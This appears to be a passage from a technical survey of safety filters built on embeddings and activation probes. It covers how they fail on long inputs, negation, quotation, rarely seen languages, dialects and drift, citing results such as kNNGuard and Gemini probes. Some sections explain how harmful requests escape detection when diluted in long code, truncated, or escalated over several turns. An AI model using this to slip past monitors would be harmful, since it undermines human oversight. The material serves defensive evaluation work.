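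They then compared each attack with the same moment in a run without the injection. Ordinary probes flagged 80% of these harmless moments (the median over six models, at a threshold of 0.5). Adding such moments and harmless text in the same format to the training data cut this to 17%. In applications not seen in training, the new data also reduced false alarms, but the share of plain-text attacks the probes flagged fell from 95% to 58%.

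### Why kNNGuard gets worse on long inputs

Even a filter that ignores length in training can fail when inputs become longer. In November 2026 Ronchetti tested this on kNNGuard, the filter by Abdelfattah and colleagues that compares a text with 100 labelled examples, using both activations and sentence embeddings. The standard examples had at most 256 tokens, while the test inputs had up to 6,459. These are the AUROC scores on harmful content, averaged over Qwen3.5-4B and Gemma-4-E4B-it:

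| Input length | Activations | Sentence embeddings | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| up to 256 tokens | 0.742 | not given | 0.778 |
| 257 to 1,000 tokens | 0.682 | 0.809 | 0.773 |
| more than 1,000 tokens | 0.554 | 0.785 | 0.721 |

On long inputs, the activation branch was barely better than guessing. Ronchetti gives three causes for kNNGuard's problems with length.

Activations shift as a text gets longer because attention at the last token combines information from more tokens. A long harmless prompt can therefore be far from the short harmless examples. Ronchetti measured the shift on HaluBench, a benchmark for checking whether an answer agrees with a source passage. For Qwen3.5-4B, the cosine similarity between the average stored example of a correct answer and the average test input with a correct answer was 0.840 for short inputs, 0.179 for medium ones and 0.255 for long ones.

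Medium inputs were further away than long ones, so length can't be the whole explanation. The short examples all came from just one of HaluBench's six source collections, and the longer inputs may also have differed in subject and style.

The other branch's encoder, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, truncates its input to the first 256 tokens. HaluBench inputs begin with the passage and end with the question and answer, so truncation removed the answer to be checked from every long input and from more than 60% of medium ones.

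The remaining cause is dilution. A single vector for a long text has to represent everything in it, and a short harmful passage contributes little. Averaging scores has the same effect. Suppose a filter divides a document into 20 chunks, and one harmful chunk scores 0.9 while the others score 0.1:

mean of all chunks = (0.9 + 19 × 0.1) / 20 = 0.14

mean of the top two = (0.9 + 0.1) / 2 = 0.5

If every chunk of a harmless document scores 0.1, the document also scores 0.1 with either method. The harmful passage therefore raises the document's score by 0.04 with the first method and by 0.4 with the second.

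Truncation reduced performance surprisingly little on harmful content, where the sentence-embedding branch still reached 0.785 on long prompts. The harm was spread across these prompts, and chunks from the beginning, middle and end all separated harmful from harmless prompts about equally well, so the first 256 tokens were enough. Truncation also made the prompts similar in length to the stored examples. The same encoder would miss a harmful paragraph on page three of an otherwise ordinary document, because truncation would remove it.

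### Matching the examples and scoring by window

Ronchetti tried several repairs, none of which required training a model. The simplest adds a second bank of 100 examples, each longer than 512 tokens, and uses it for every input above 256 tokens. A larger encoder, Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, can read the whole text. Window scoring reads the language model's activations at every 256th token, divides the text into overlapping chunks for the encoder, and averages the two highest scores in each branch. These are the AUROC scores on harmful prompts of more than 1,000 tokens:

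| Set-up | Activations | Sentence embeddings | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| original short examples | 0.554 | 0.785 | 0.721 |
| separate bank of long examples | 0.722 | 0.894 | 0.886 |
| long examples and larger encoder | 0.722 | 0.847 | 0.828 |
| long examples, larger encoder and windows | 0.828 | 0.853 | 0.853 |

Window scoring gave the activation branch its best result, but the best combined score came from the separate bank alone. Whenever the filter used long examples, sentence embeddings did at least as well on their own as in combination with activations, so an operator who only moderates long prompts could probably leave out the activation branch.

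The encoder that read everything did worse than the one that stopped after 256 tokens, because it had to fit texts of very different lengths into one vector. The truncated encoder's gain from the new bank, from 0.785 to 0.894, is harder to explain. A better match in length can't be the main reason, since that encoder never sees more than 256 tokens. The long examples were probably also more like the long test prompts in content and style.

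Mixing short and long examples in one bank of 100 gave a combined score of 0.876 on long prompts, but it lowered the score on short prompts from 0.810 to 0.791 with Qwen and from 0.746 to 0.700 with Gemma. Two separate banks avoid this loss, though they require twice as many labeled examples.

Taking only the highest window score worked slightly less well for activations than averaging the top two (0.815 against 0.828). The more windows a text has, the greater the chance that one of them scores high by accident. If each harmless chunk has an independent 2% chance of passing the threshold, the chance that at least one of 20 does so is

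1 − 0.98²⁰ = 33%

The chance that two or more do so is only 6%.

Embedding text in separate chunks is a poor way to catch harm that appears only when distant parts are read together, because each chunk's embedding reflects only the text inside it. Windows over activations keep more of the context, because the activations at token 512 also reflect the 511 tokens before it.

### Checking an answer against a source

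None of these repairs helped sentence embeddings detect answers that contradict their source. On HaluBench, AUROC stayed between about 0.46 and 0.56 for every input length and set-up, even on short inputs that fit within the encoder's input limit.

Suppose a passage states that a medical trial enrolled 120 patients and that 14 of them withdrew, and the question is how many withdrew. The answers "14" and "120" are both about the same trial and use numbers from the passage, so an input with the correct answer has nearly the same embedding as one with the wrong answer. The closest examples in the bank may be about other medical trials, and whether their answers were correct is no evidence about this one.

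A language model can use attention to compare the answer with the passage. The activation branch had an AUROC of 0.994 on short inputs, although the examples came from a single source collection, which may have made the task easier. On medium inputs, it reached 0.853 with a mixture of short and long examples. On long inputs, its best result was 0.607, which window scoring lowered to 0.562. The answer comes at the end, so most windows contain activations from before the model has read it.

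Adding the sentence embeddings made the filter worse. On long inputs with the separate bank, the combined score was 0.515, compared with 0.607 for activations alone. Ronchetti recommends turning the embedding branch off for this task.

### Probes for Gemini

Google DeepMind had a similar problem with much longer inputs. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of the probes only on short prompts and a few conversations, then tested the probes on requests placed before, after or within large amounts of code. The harmless long prompts, which they built similarly, averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

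| How the probe combines tokens | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| plain average | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| weighted average (attention) | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| highest running average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| highest single tokens | 8.4% | 0.0% | 44.0% |
| highest ten-token window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| weighted average, trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |

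The plain average missed almost every long attack because the ordinary tokens diluted the harmful ones. The attention probe learns to give suspicious tokens more weight, but its weights must add up to 1 over the whole text. If ten harmful tokens each get 100 times the weight of an ordinary token, they have half the total weight among 1,000 ordinary tokens but about 0.1% among 900,000.

Scoring a prompt by its highest-scoring tokens solves that problem but causes false positives. In a prompt of almost a million tokens, some harmless tokens will score high by chance, and this probe flagged 44% of the harmless long prompts. The running average, which Anthropic used in its 2025 probes, also produced false positives, but fewer.

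Kramár and colleagues chose a compromise for their further experiments. The probe computes a weighted average within every run of ten consecutive tokens and uses the highest result:

score = max over t of (Σ αⱼvⱼ / Σ αⱼ), where j runs from t − 9 to t

Here vⱼ is the probe's score for token j and αⱼ is its weight. Each weight is relative only to the others in the same ten-token window, so the rest of a long prompt doesn't dilute it. Training the attention probe on long prompts gave similar results but cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. Google drew on these findings for the probes it now runs on Gemini.

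The long attacks in this test combined short harmful requests with large amounts of code on related subjects. The harm was still in one short passage, where a ten-token window should work best. Harm that builds up over a conversation was harder to detect. The window probe missed 26.3% of attacks that escalated over several turns, three times its miss rate for short prompts. It also flagged 11.5% of harmless conversations about security. Its training data included only 41 multi-turn attacks, so more examples might help.

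Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to act as the filter, missed 13.5% of the multi-turn attacks and flagged 19.7% of the harmless conversations. The running-average probe missed 5.4% of the attacks but flagged 75.4% of the harmless conversations.

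## Why do embeddings confuse texts that should be judged differently?

Embeddings can fail even on one short sentence that the encoder reads in full, because the similarity that general-purpose encoders learn depends more on topic than on intent, negation or the writer's attitude. On long inputs, filters also fail because they dilute the harmful passage or cut it off.

Standard tests reward encoders for matching texts by topic. In STSB, a common benchmark, people rated how similar pairs of sentences are. With ratings rescaled to 0–1, 0 means different topics, 0.2 means the same topic but little else in common, and 0.6 means roughly the same content with some important difference. Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, points out that this scale mostly measures topic and leaves out negation. An encoder can therefore do well on the benchmark and still give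 nearly the same embedding to an instruction and a warning against it.

### Negation

Adding the word "never" to "you should mix bleach and ammonia" turns dangerous advice into a safety warning.

Cao tested encoders on sentences paired with their negations, which were made by automatically adding or removing "not". For "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity", eight of nine encoders gave the negation a higher cosine similarity than the paraphrase "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity", which people had rated 0.96 for similarity. The ninth gave both 0.95. Across the benchmark, sentences were closer to their negation than to a roughly similar sentence (rated 0.6 to 0.8) in 51.57% of cases. The negation was also closer than a near-paraphrase (rated above 0.8) in almost a quarter of cases.

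Such similarities can make a nearest-neighbour vote give the wrong result. Suppose a reference bank contains the dangerous bleach instruction, with a similarity of 0.94 to the warning, and a harmless paraphrase of the warning, with a similarity of 0.82. These values are borrowed from one encoder's results in the polar bear example. The distances are 0.06 and 0.18, and their inverses give weights of 16.7 and 5.6. The dangerous instruction's share of the total weight is the score, 16.7/22.2 = 0.75, so a filter with a threshold of 0.5 blocks the warning.

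A trained classifier head can separate such texts better than cosine similarity can, because it can give a small difference a large weight. In an invented example, the instruction has the embedding (0.9, 0.1) and the warning has (0.9, −0.1), so their cosine similarity is 0.98. Logistic regression with weights (0, 20) gives sums of 2 and −2, so the probability of harm is 0.88 for the instruction and 0.12 for the warning.

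Real embeddings contain a usable signal of negation. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) found that, in an encoder for images and text, adding "not" to a text shifted its embedding by 31% of the embedding's length. The shifts for different concepts pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.62.

Cao used the signal without retraining the encoder. The method measures how much each dimension of the embedding helps place a sentence closer to its paraphrase than to its negation, then gives the most helpful dimensions more weight. On a three-choice test that mixed negations and antonyms, eight general-purpose encoders averaged 59.2%, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Learning the weights from 200 examples raised the average to 73.7%, and using 1,000 examples raised it only to 75.2%.

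Finding the negation isn't enough, though, because negation can also create harm. "You should take your insulin" is good advice for a person with diabetes, but "you should never take your insulin" could kill them. Suppose "never" shifted every embedding by exactly the same amount. It would then also change the sum z in logistic regression by the same amount for both subjects:

z(never mix bleach) − z(mix bleach) = z(never take insulin) − z(take insulin)

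The filter works only if the left side is negative and the right side is positive, which no choice of weights can achieve. A small neural network or a fine-tuned encoder could combine subject and negation. The measured shifts are similar but not identical, so real encoders already combine the two to some extent, and logistic regression may do somewhat better than this example suggests.

Developers can also train the encoder on negated sentences. In *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations*, Truong, Verspoor and colleagues (2025) had GPT-3.5 write four negated and two hedged versions of each of 31,000 sentences. They then fine-tuned the encoder MPNet to place each sentence's embedding closer to those of its hedged versions (e.g. with "probably") and further from those of its negated versions. The table shows cosine similarities to "Global warming is real".

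| Message of the other sentence | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Warming is a hoax | 0.81 | 0.39 |
| The evidence for warming is too weak | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| Warming is beyond doubt | 0.78 | 0.85 |

Before the training, the flat contradiction scored higher than the emphatic agreement.

The improvement on harder tests was large but incomplete. In NevIR, for example, each item has two queries that differ in negation, and the encoder has to rank the same two documents correctly for both. MPNet did this for 8.1% of items, and the fine-tuned version did it for 40.6%. Guessing would give 25%, and MPNet probably scored lower because it usually ranked the documents the same way for both queries.

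The training also lowered MPNet's average score on general retrieval tasks from 43.1 to 35.8, while raising its average on classification tasks from 65.1 to 69.7. This change may suit a filter with a trained head, but a filter that looks up similar examples depends on retrieval.

Newer kinds of encoder have the same weakness. *The Sound of Absence* (2026) tested encoders that match text with audio. In one of them, WAVE-7B, negating a sound in a description changed the embedding only 12% as much as replacing it with a different sound.

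### Quoting abuse and committing it

People who argue against abuse or false claims often have to repeat them. One social media post calls a vaccine an experimental gene therapy, and a reply says, "The claim that the vaccine is an experimental gene therapy is inaccurate." Philosophers distinguish between using words, as the post does, and mentioning them, as the reply does. The two texts share a topic and a key phrase, so an encoder trained for general similarity is likely to place them close together.

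In *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024) tested classifiers on pairs of posts and replies. The longest run of words that a reply shared with the original post averaged 3.4 words. The classifiers were ToxiGen HateBERT and two RoBERTa models, which are fine-tuned encoders; Perspective, a moderation service from Google; and GPT-4, a language model prompted with the task.

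| Classifier | Task | Harmful posts flagged | Replies flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxiGen HateBERT | hate speech | 22% | 24% |
| Perspective (toxicity) | hate speech | 63% | 20% |
| RoBERTa | hate speech | 73% | 18% |
| GPT-4 | hate speech | 80% | 9% |
| RoBERTa | misinformation | 95% | 98% |
| GPT-4 | misinformation | 92% | 10% |

ToxiGen HateBERT flagged replies about as often as the hate speech they answered, so it did no better than guessing on these pairs. The RoBERTa misinformation classifier flagged nearly everything. But the other RoBERTa classifier separated the two kinds of text fairly well, so a fine-tuned encoder can learn some of the distinction. The hate speech figures are uncertain by roughly 5 to 10 percentage points either way.

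GPT-4 wrongly flagged 15.8% of the replies that it had mistaken for use in a separate test, but only 4.5% of those it had correctly recognised as mention. Explaining the distinction between use and mention in the prompt reduced the language models' errors. A frozen encoder with a classifier head has no prompt, so its developers would have to supply labelled examples of quotation and rebuttal instead.

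Some counterspeech deserves its high toxicity scores. *Assessing How Hate, Counterspeech, and Toxicity Affect Hate Group Newcomers* (2024) removed quoted passages from counterspeech and replaced common slurs with "person". The average toxicity scores hardly changed, which suggests that many of the replies were hostile in their own words. This check would miss mentions of other people's words that lack quotation marks, which Gligorić and colleagues note are common online.

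In commercial filters, quotation and negation seem to cause only a minority of false alarms. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) tested five moderation services on hate-speech collections, and two researchers sorted 928 false alarms by cause. Depending on the service, counterspeech accounted for 6% to 9%, negation for 0% to 5%, and descriptive statements about a group for 9% to 35%. These shares depend on how often each kind of text appears in the collections. The errors also can't be traced to embeddings, because the companies disclose little about how their filters work.

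A different architecture may not solve the problem either. *Policy Over Purpose* (November 2026) compared how eight language models and moderation systems, along with Perspective, handled slurs that the targeted groups have reclaimed. None reliably agreed with annotators from those groups, and systems built for moderation had no clear advantage over general-purpose models.

### Harmless requests that look harmful

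"How do I open the lock on my neighbour's door?" and "How do I open the lock on my own door?" share a subject and a method but differ in whether the person asking has the right to open the door. General-purpose embeddings represent the subject well but this difference poorly. Broyde and Joshi showed this with medical pairs, where classifiers on two frozen encoders missed many more of the harmful requests when those requests contained no telltale words.

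A filter can also flag a harmless request because it contains an alarming word. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) gives the example "How can I not bomb the test at school?", where "bomb" means to fail.

Guardrails built from language models now correctly classify most harmless prompts that sound dangerous. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) reports that the guardrail Arbiter wrongly flagged 4.80% of harmless prompts on XSTest, the collection that includes the question about killing a Python process. Arbiter writes out its reasoning before classifying a prompt. A later model, LR-Guard, reasons in its internal representations instead and had a lower false-positive rate.

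More alarming words still make false alarms more likely. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) tested guardrails on NotInject, a set of harmless prompts with one, two or three words typical of prompt injection. These are the false-positive rates:

| Guardrail | One trigger word | Three trigger words |
|---|---|---|
| Granite | 1.77% | 10.62% |
| Qwen3Guard | 0% | 3.54% |
| WildGuard | 0.88% | 2.65% |
| LLaDA-Guard | 0% | 0% |

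Judging from the percentages, each group had 113 prompts, so Granite's false alarms rose from 2 to 12 and WildGuard's from 1 to 3. Only Granite's increase is large enough to be convincing. NotInject also contains no attacks, so a filter that never flagged anything would get a perfect score.

These guardrails generate or process text with a full language model, so their results don't apply to a small encoder with a classifier head. Tests of embedding filters often leave out look-alike prompts. For example, Reflex-Guard's harmless test prompts were ordinary instructions.

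In Reflex-Guard, Ahmed and colleagues tested two methods on the same frozen embeddings. A vote among the five nearest neighbours caught 86.0% of harmful prompts, while logistic regression caught 94.7%. Part of the gap comes from where the threshold falls, since the vote had higher precision (96.3% against 93.6%). But logistic regression also had a higher AUROC (0.984 against 0.969), which doesn't depend on the threshold. The advantage of a trained classifier should be larger when harmful and harmless texts share a topic, as they did in Kadadekar's test, where similarity to the average safe answer worked about as well as guessing.

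Developers can also add difficult harmless examples to the training data. *CAPTURE* (2025) used GPT-4o to write harmless prompts around known trigger words, 339 for training and 171 for validation and testing. It then fine-tuned DeBERTa, an encoder similar to BERT, separately for questions about Python, films and shares.

Training on matched harmless text can make a filter too lenient. After such training, Kale and Vishwanath's prompt-injection probes raised far fewer false alarms, but they also caught far fewer plain-text attacks in new applications. Developers therefore need to measure recall again after adding harmless examples.

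### Why cosine similarity is not a fixed measure of meaning

Even without negation or quotation, a cosine of 0.8 has no fixed meaning. In some models, training doesn't determine the cosines. *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) proved this for linear matrix factorisation, a type of recommendation system. It gives every user and every product a vector and predicts a user's interest in a product from the dot product of their vectors.

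Suppose two products have the vectors (1, 1) and (1, 0). Their cosine similarity is

1 / (√2 × 1) = 0.71

Now stretch the first axis tenfold, so that the vectors become (10, 1) and (10, 0):

100 / (√101 × 10) = 0.995

The system can compensate by dividing the first entry of every user's vector by ten. A user with the vector (2, 3) originally had scores of 5 and 2 for the two products. That vector becomes (0.2, 3), and the scores for the stretched products are still 5 and 2, but the two products have gone from moderately similar to almost the same.

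Whether training permits this depends on the penalty that it uses to keep the numbers small. In the notation of Steck and colleagues, X is the table of past choices, A and B are the learned matrices, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The two versions they studied are:

‖X − XABᵀ‖² + λ‖ABᵀ‖²

‖X − XABᵀ‖² + λ(‖XA‖² + ‖B‖²)

The first version penalises only the matrix product ABᵀ, which stays the same if one matrix is stretched and the other shrunk to match. Such rescaling gives an equally good solution but can change the cosines, so they are arbitrary. In one extreme case, every product has a cosine of 0 with every other product. The second version penalises the user and product vectors separately, which fixes the scale and gives unique cosines. Steck and colleagues expect similar or worse problems in deep networks, but their proof doesn't cover those networks.

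Most modern sentence encoders avoid this particular problem. *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026) shows that the freedom to rescale disappears if training forces every vector to have length 1, as contrastive training with cosine similarity does. Normalising the vectors after training doesn't help, because the arbitrary stretching has already changed their directions. A filter that compares a language model's raw activations by cosine may therefore be less safe than one that uses a sentence encoder.

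The cosines a sentence encoder produces depend on which pairs of texts its developers treated as similar in training. MPNet, one such encoder, gave a cosine of 0.81 to two sentences that contradict each other. Bouhsine therefore goes too far in concluding that the cosines of sentence encoders reflect genuine relationships in meaning.

The range of cosine scores also differs between encoders. For sentence pairs that people rated as almost unrelated, Cao found cosines mostly between 0.2 and 0.8, but between 0.6 and 1 for the E5 family. A threshold of 0.7 that works with one encoder could flag nearly everything with another, so an operator has to choose a new threshold after changing encoders. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) offers a simple check of whether cosine is reliable for a particular encoder.

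Word frequency also affects cosine similarity. *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity* (2022) compared contextual vectors for different uses of the same word in the same sense. Each doubling of the word's frequency lowered the cosine by about 0.01, so a word 1,000 times as common as another would have a cosine about 0.1 lower.

### How many combinations a single vector can retrieve

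An encoder's vector length also limits which groups of stored items a search can return. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, considered a collection of n items in which every possible group of k items should be the top result for some query. They required each item in the group to score higher than every other item by at least 2γ. The number of entries in the vector, d, must then satisfy

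d ≥ log C(n, k) / log(1 + 1/γ)

where C(n, k) is the number of different groups of k items. The proof rests on available space. Each group needs its own query vector, the required gap in scores keeps those query vectors at least 2γ apart, and only a limited number of points with that spacing fit in d dimensions.

For kNNGuard's bank of 100 examples and 13 neighbours, with γ = 0.1, the formula gives a minimum of 16 entries, and kNNGuard's small encoder has 384. The formula gives only a lower bound, and the true requirement is higher. When Weller and colleagues optimised vectors directly for 100 items and groups of two, they needed more than 18 entries, although the bound was 4. If the requirement for kNNGuard's bank were also 4.5 times the bound, it would be 72 entries, still well below 384.

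The number of dimensions an embedding needs grows slowly with the size of the bank. *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* (Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for n examples and k neighbours, a number of dimensions proportional to k log(n/k) is both necessary and sufficient for the widest possible gap in scores. With 10 neighbours, growing a bank from 1,000 to 1 million examples would therefore require only about 2.5 times as many dimensions.

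Real encoders perform far worse than these limits allow. Weller and colleagues built a test called LIMIT from short texts about what people like and questions such as "Who likes apples?" Each question had two correct texts among 50,000, and leading encoders struggled to place even 20% of the correct texts in their top 100. In a version with only 46 texts, the best encoder found less than 60% of the correct texts in its top two results, while the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro answered all 1,000 questions correctly.

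Vector length can't explain the failure on the small version, because vectors with 12 entries solved it when optimised directly. Fine-tuning on similar examples barely helped. *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard* (2026) found that, on realistic benchmarks, encoders also fall well short of what their stored vectors would permit, and it proved that learning to produce the right query vector can be hard in itself.

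These limits probably matter little for a filter that classifies a text by a vote among its nearest neighbours in a reference bank, because it doesn't have to retrieve one exact set of examples. If it finds five harmful neighbours instead of five slightly closer ones that are also harmful, the verdict is the same. Weller and colleagues have no result for searches that tolerate some mistakes.

The limits matter more when a policy combines conditions, such as blocking advice on medicine doses only if it concerns a child and doesn't come from a doctor. In *Retrieval Needs Multivectors*, Garg and Shiragur (2026) proved that for some collections, a single vector per text would need exponentially many entries to rank every relevant item first, while several vectors per text need far fewer entries in total. On their benchmark, single-vector encoders did poorly and improved only slightly with fine-tuning,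 whereas multi-vector models improved substantially. An operator with such a policy could also train a separate classifier for each condition and combine the outputs with a written rule.

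## Where do embedding filters fail across languages, groups and time?

Most encoders work best on standard English, and the confusions described in the previous section occur even there. Filters often do worse on languages that were rare in the encoder's training, on the speech of groups whose words annotators misread, and on text that differs from the training data.

### Languages the encoder rarely saw

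An encoder reliably places a sentence near its translation only if its training covered both languages well. When a language has little training data, the tokenizer tends to cut its words into short fragments, and the encoder has few examples from which to learn what those fragments mean together. The resulting vector may capture little of the text's meaning.

In *Omnilingual SONAR*, Janeiro, Huguet Cabot and colleagues (2026) measured this by searching for each sentence's English translation among many candidates. The table shows how often the candidate with the highest cosine similarity was not the correct translation.

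| Encoder | 80 widely supported languages | 201 languages | 1,560 languages (Bible text) |
|---|---|---|---|
| mE5-large | 0.3% | 7.5% | 72.4% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | 13.3% | 27.0% | 85.4% |
| OmniSONAR | 0.1% | 0.7% | 3.9% |

The last column uses different texts, which may explain some of the increase. But OmniSONAR, which Meta trained on more than 4,200 language varieties, made few errors on those texts, so missing language coverage is probably the main cause.

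A classifier head trained on other languages inherits these errors. If the embedding of a translation differs from that of the original by e, the sum in logistic regression becomes

w · (x + e) + b = (w · x + b) + w · e

The last term can raise or lower the score. In the earlier example, "kill the man next door" had the embedding (0.1, 0.9, 0.3) and a 0.53 probability of being harmful. If the encoder misplaced a translation of that sentence at (0.5, 0.5, 0.2), the same weights would give it a probability of 0.45, and a filter with a threshold of 0.5 would allow the threat.

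*Omnilingual MT* (2026) tests both parts of this explanation with a toxicity classifier, a small network on a frozen encoder, using labelled data in 30 languages. Replacing an encoder for 200 languages with OmniSONAR raised AUROC from 0.787 to 0.839, while tuning the network added only 0.006. When the developers trained the network on English and Spanish alone, average AUROC across languages fell from 0.854 to 0.821, and individual languages ranged from 0.623 to 0.974. Most languages had fewer than 250 test sentences, so chance accounts for some of that range. Nobody has tested the classifier on the other 1,570 or so languages that the encoder supports.

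A single threshold can also be wrong for some languages. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, tested a fine-tuned multilingual encoder whose typical score for harmless text was 0.03 in French but 0.83 in Portuguese. At a threshold of 0.5, most of the harmless Portuguese cases would count as toxic. *Omnilingual MT* uses a simple correction when it checks translations for added toxicity. It subtracts from each logit z the average logit μ of harmless sentences in the same language:

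z′ = z − μ

This makes scores from different languages more comparable, but it can't help if the classifier ranks harmful and harmless texts in the wrong order within a language.

Ranking was the larger problem in Sabadin and colleagues' tests, which used hate-speech cases in eleven languages. The harmless cases included rebuttals, negated hate and neutral mentions of a group. The harmful ones expressed hate without slurs or explicit insults. Each cell below shows the share of harmless cases the system flagged, followed by the share of harmful cases it missed.

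| System | English | Arabic | Hindi in Latin letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned encoder | 52% / 42% | 44% / 52% | 58% / 19% |
| Qwen3Guard (8 billion parameters) | 26% / 9% | 29% / 63% | 20% / 77% |
| PolyGuard | 61% / 1% | 69% / 16% | 57% / 40% |

The fine-tuned encoder separated the cases poorly in every language, with an AUROC between 0.52 and 0.64. The other two systems, guardrails built from language models, reached 0.84 and 0.87 in English but only 0.59 in Arabic and 0.54 in romanised Hindi. Native speakers had little trouble with the same cases.

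A larger model mostly helped in languages where the filter already worked well. Going from the smallest Qwen3Guard to the 8-billion-parameter version raised average AUROC from 0.65 to 0.81 in nine languages, but only from 0.55 to 0.59 in Arabic and not at all in romanised Hindi. The larger version also flagged fewer harmless cases in romanised Hindi than in any other language, so an operator who checked only false alarms would overestimate how well it works there.

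These tests measure how well the two guardrails detect hate speech, but their developers built them to judge requests to a language model. Small samples also exaggerate differences between languages. Sabadin and colleagues calculate that if ten languages all had a true error rate of 10%, tests with 100 cases per language would still show an average gap of 9.2 percentage points between the best and the worst. The gaps in missed hate speech here are much larger than chance would produce.

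The most reliable remedy is labelled data in the target language, according to *When Does Hate Transfer?* (2026), which compared hate-speech training across fourteen languages. Data from a group of related languages sometimes worked as well or better. Explicit hate transferred well even between distant languages, but hate that depends on local culture did not. *CREST* (2025) aims to cover 100 languages by fine-tuning an encoder on safety data translated into 13 of them, chosen to represent clusters of similar languages. Translation can't supply insults or coded threats that exist only in the target language. Even a filter designed for a particular country can have gaps, as LionGuard 2's weaker scores in Tamil show.

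### SITO: English, Ukrainian and Surzhyk

The commercial service Tuteliq Detect, which screens messages for fraud, bullying, gambling harm and similar problems, showed no loss of recall outside English in one test. Tuzhykov (2026), in *SITO*, tested it in October 2026 on 2,332 messages written by language models. Many of the harmless messages closely resemble harmful ones, and some messages are in Surzhyk, a mixture of Ukrainian and Russian.

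| Language | Messages | False-positive rate | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1,410 | 1.3% (0.7–2.4) | 88.6% (86.1–90.7) |
| Ukrainian, original | 337 | 4.3% (2.1–8.7) | 92.6% (87.8–95.6) |
| Ukrainian, translated from English | 238 | 0.8% (0.1–4.6) | 94.1% (88.3–97.1) |
| Surzhyk | 95 | 0.0% (0.0–7.6) | 97.9% (89.1–99.6) |

The translated messages give the fairest comparison because the content is the same. Of the 238 messages, the service classified 4 correctly only in English and 7 correctly only in Ukrainian, a difference that chance easily explains. The sample is so small that the false-positive rate for Surzhyk could still be several times the English rate.

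Recall depended more on who was speaking than on the language. It was 95.1% on messages from perpetrators but 63.6% on bystanders' reports of ongoing harm. Tuzhykov sent these reports without the optional settings that the service offers for them.

The results can't be credited to embeddings, because Tuteliq has not published the design of the deployed service and its public model card describes a different model. ImproveIT Solutions, which Tuteliq had engaged for the purpose, commissioned and paid for the study, though Tuteliq could only correct factual errors in it. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, whose lead author is Tuteliq's founder, argues for the kind of detection the company is developing.

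### Dialect and the names of groups

A classifier can learn that naming a group is a sign of abuse. Suppose that k of n training texts containing the word "gay" have the label "hateful", and that the classifier has nothing else to go on. The logistic regression loss for these texts is

−[k log p + (n − k) log(1 − p)]

which is smallest at p = k/n. The authors of *Lost in Moderation* found that 85% of the sentences in the HateXplain collection that contained neutral words for marginalised groups had the label "hate speech". A classifier that relied only on those words would give "my brother is gay" a 0.85 probability of being hateful. Real classifiers also use the other words, but a short neutral sentence gives them little to weigh against the association.

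Embeddings can spread bias from one word to another because related words have similar vectors. A classifier head that learns to treat one name for a group as a sign of harm will probably give higher scores to other names for that group, even if those names never appeared in its labelled data.

Dixon and colleagues showed in 2018 that classifiers wrongly treat the names of groups as signs of toxicity when abusive training examples mention them unusually often. Sap and colleagues found in 2019 that classifiers trained on common hate-speech collections labeled tweets in African American English offensive up to twice as often as other tweets, because the human labels already contained the bias. Annotators were significantly less likely to call a tweet offensive when the researchers told them its probable dialect.

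Later audits found similar errors in commercial services. *Lost in Moderation* compared sentences that named a marginalised group with copies that named a majority group. In tests in 2024, the word "gay" raised the hate score by 0.24 on average, while the names of Latino groups often lowered it slightly. Google's service labelled 385 of 400 texts about Jewish people toxic, including at least 185 of the 200 that were harmless.

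A filter can be accurate on average and still be biased against particular groups. Of the five companies' services, Amazon's was among the most accurate overall, but it had the strongest bias against words for Muslims and Jews. OpenAI's had the least bias across groups. Only Amazon disclosed its type of model, which is based on a multilingual BERT and is therefore an embedding-based filter.

Developers can correct the association by adding harmless text about the same groups. If 850 of 1,000 training sentences that name a group are hateful, adding 700 harmless ones lowers k/n from 0.85 to 0.5. Dixon and colleagues balanced their training data this way and reduced the bias without making the classifier worse overall. In an older test that Sabadin and colleagues describe, four hate-speech classifiers handled harmless swearing almost perfectly but correctly classified only about 18% to 40% of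 cases in which people used a reclaimed slur for their own group. The likely reason is that the training data contained plenty of harmless swearing but few reclaimed slurs.

Rebalancing doesn't correct wrong labels, so developers need annotators who understand the dialect they are labeling. Raising the threshold for speakers of a dialect would reduce false alarms but also let through more abuse written in that dialect.

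### New slang, new topics and unfamiliar sources

Even a well-balanced training set becomes outdated as words take on new meanings. A frozen encoder can't learn these meanings, and retraining the classifier head helps only if the encoder's vectors already separate the new uses from the old ones. Otherwise, developers have to fine-tune the encoder on newly labeled examples.

Operators may not notice the change if they monitor only the overall mix of text. Attacks on a particular group could triple from 1% to 3% of comments while 98% of the traffic looks the same as before. *DriftGuard* (Xin, Cai and colleagues, 2026) therefore tracks five signals, including attacks on identity groups, the classifier's uncertainty, and missed toxic comments as a share of all comments. Measuring missed comments requires labels, which a live service gets only after people have reviewed a sample.

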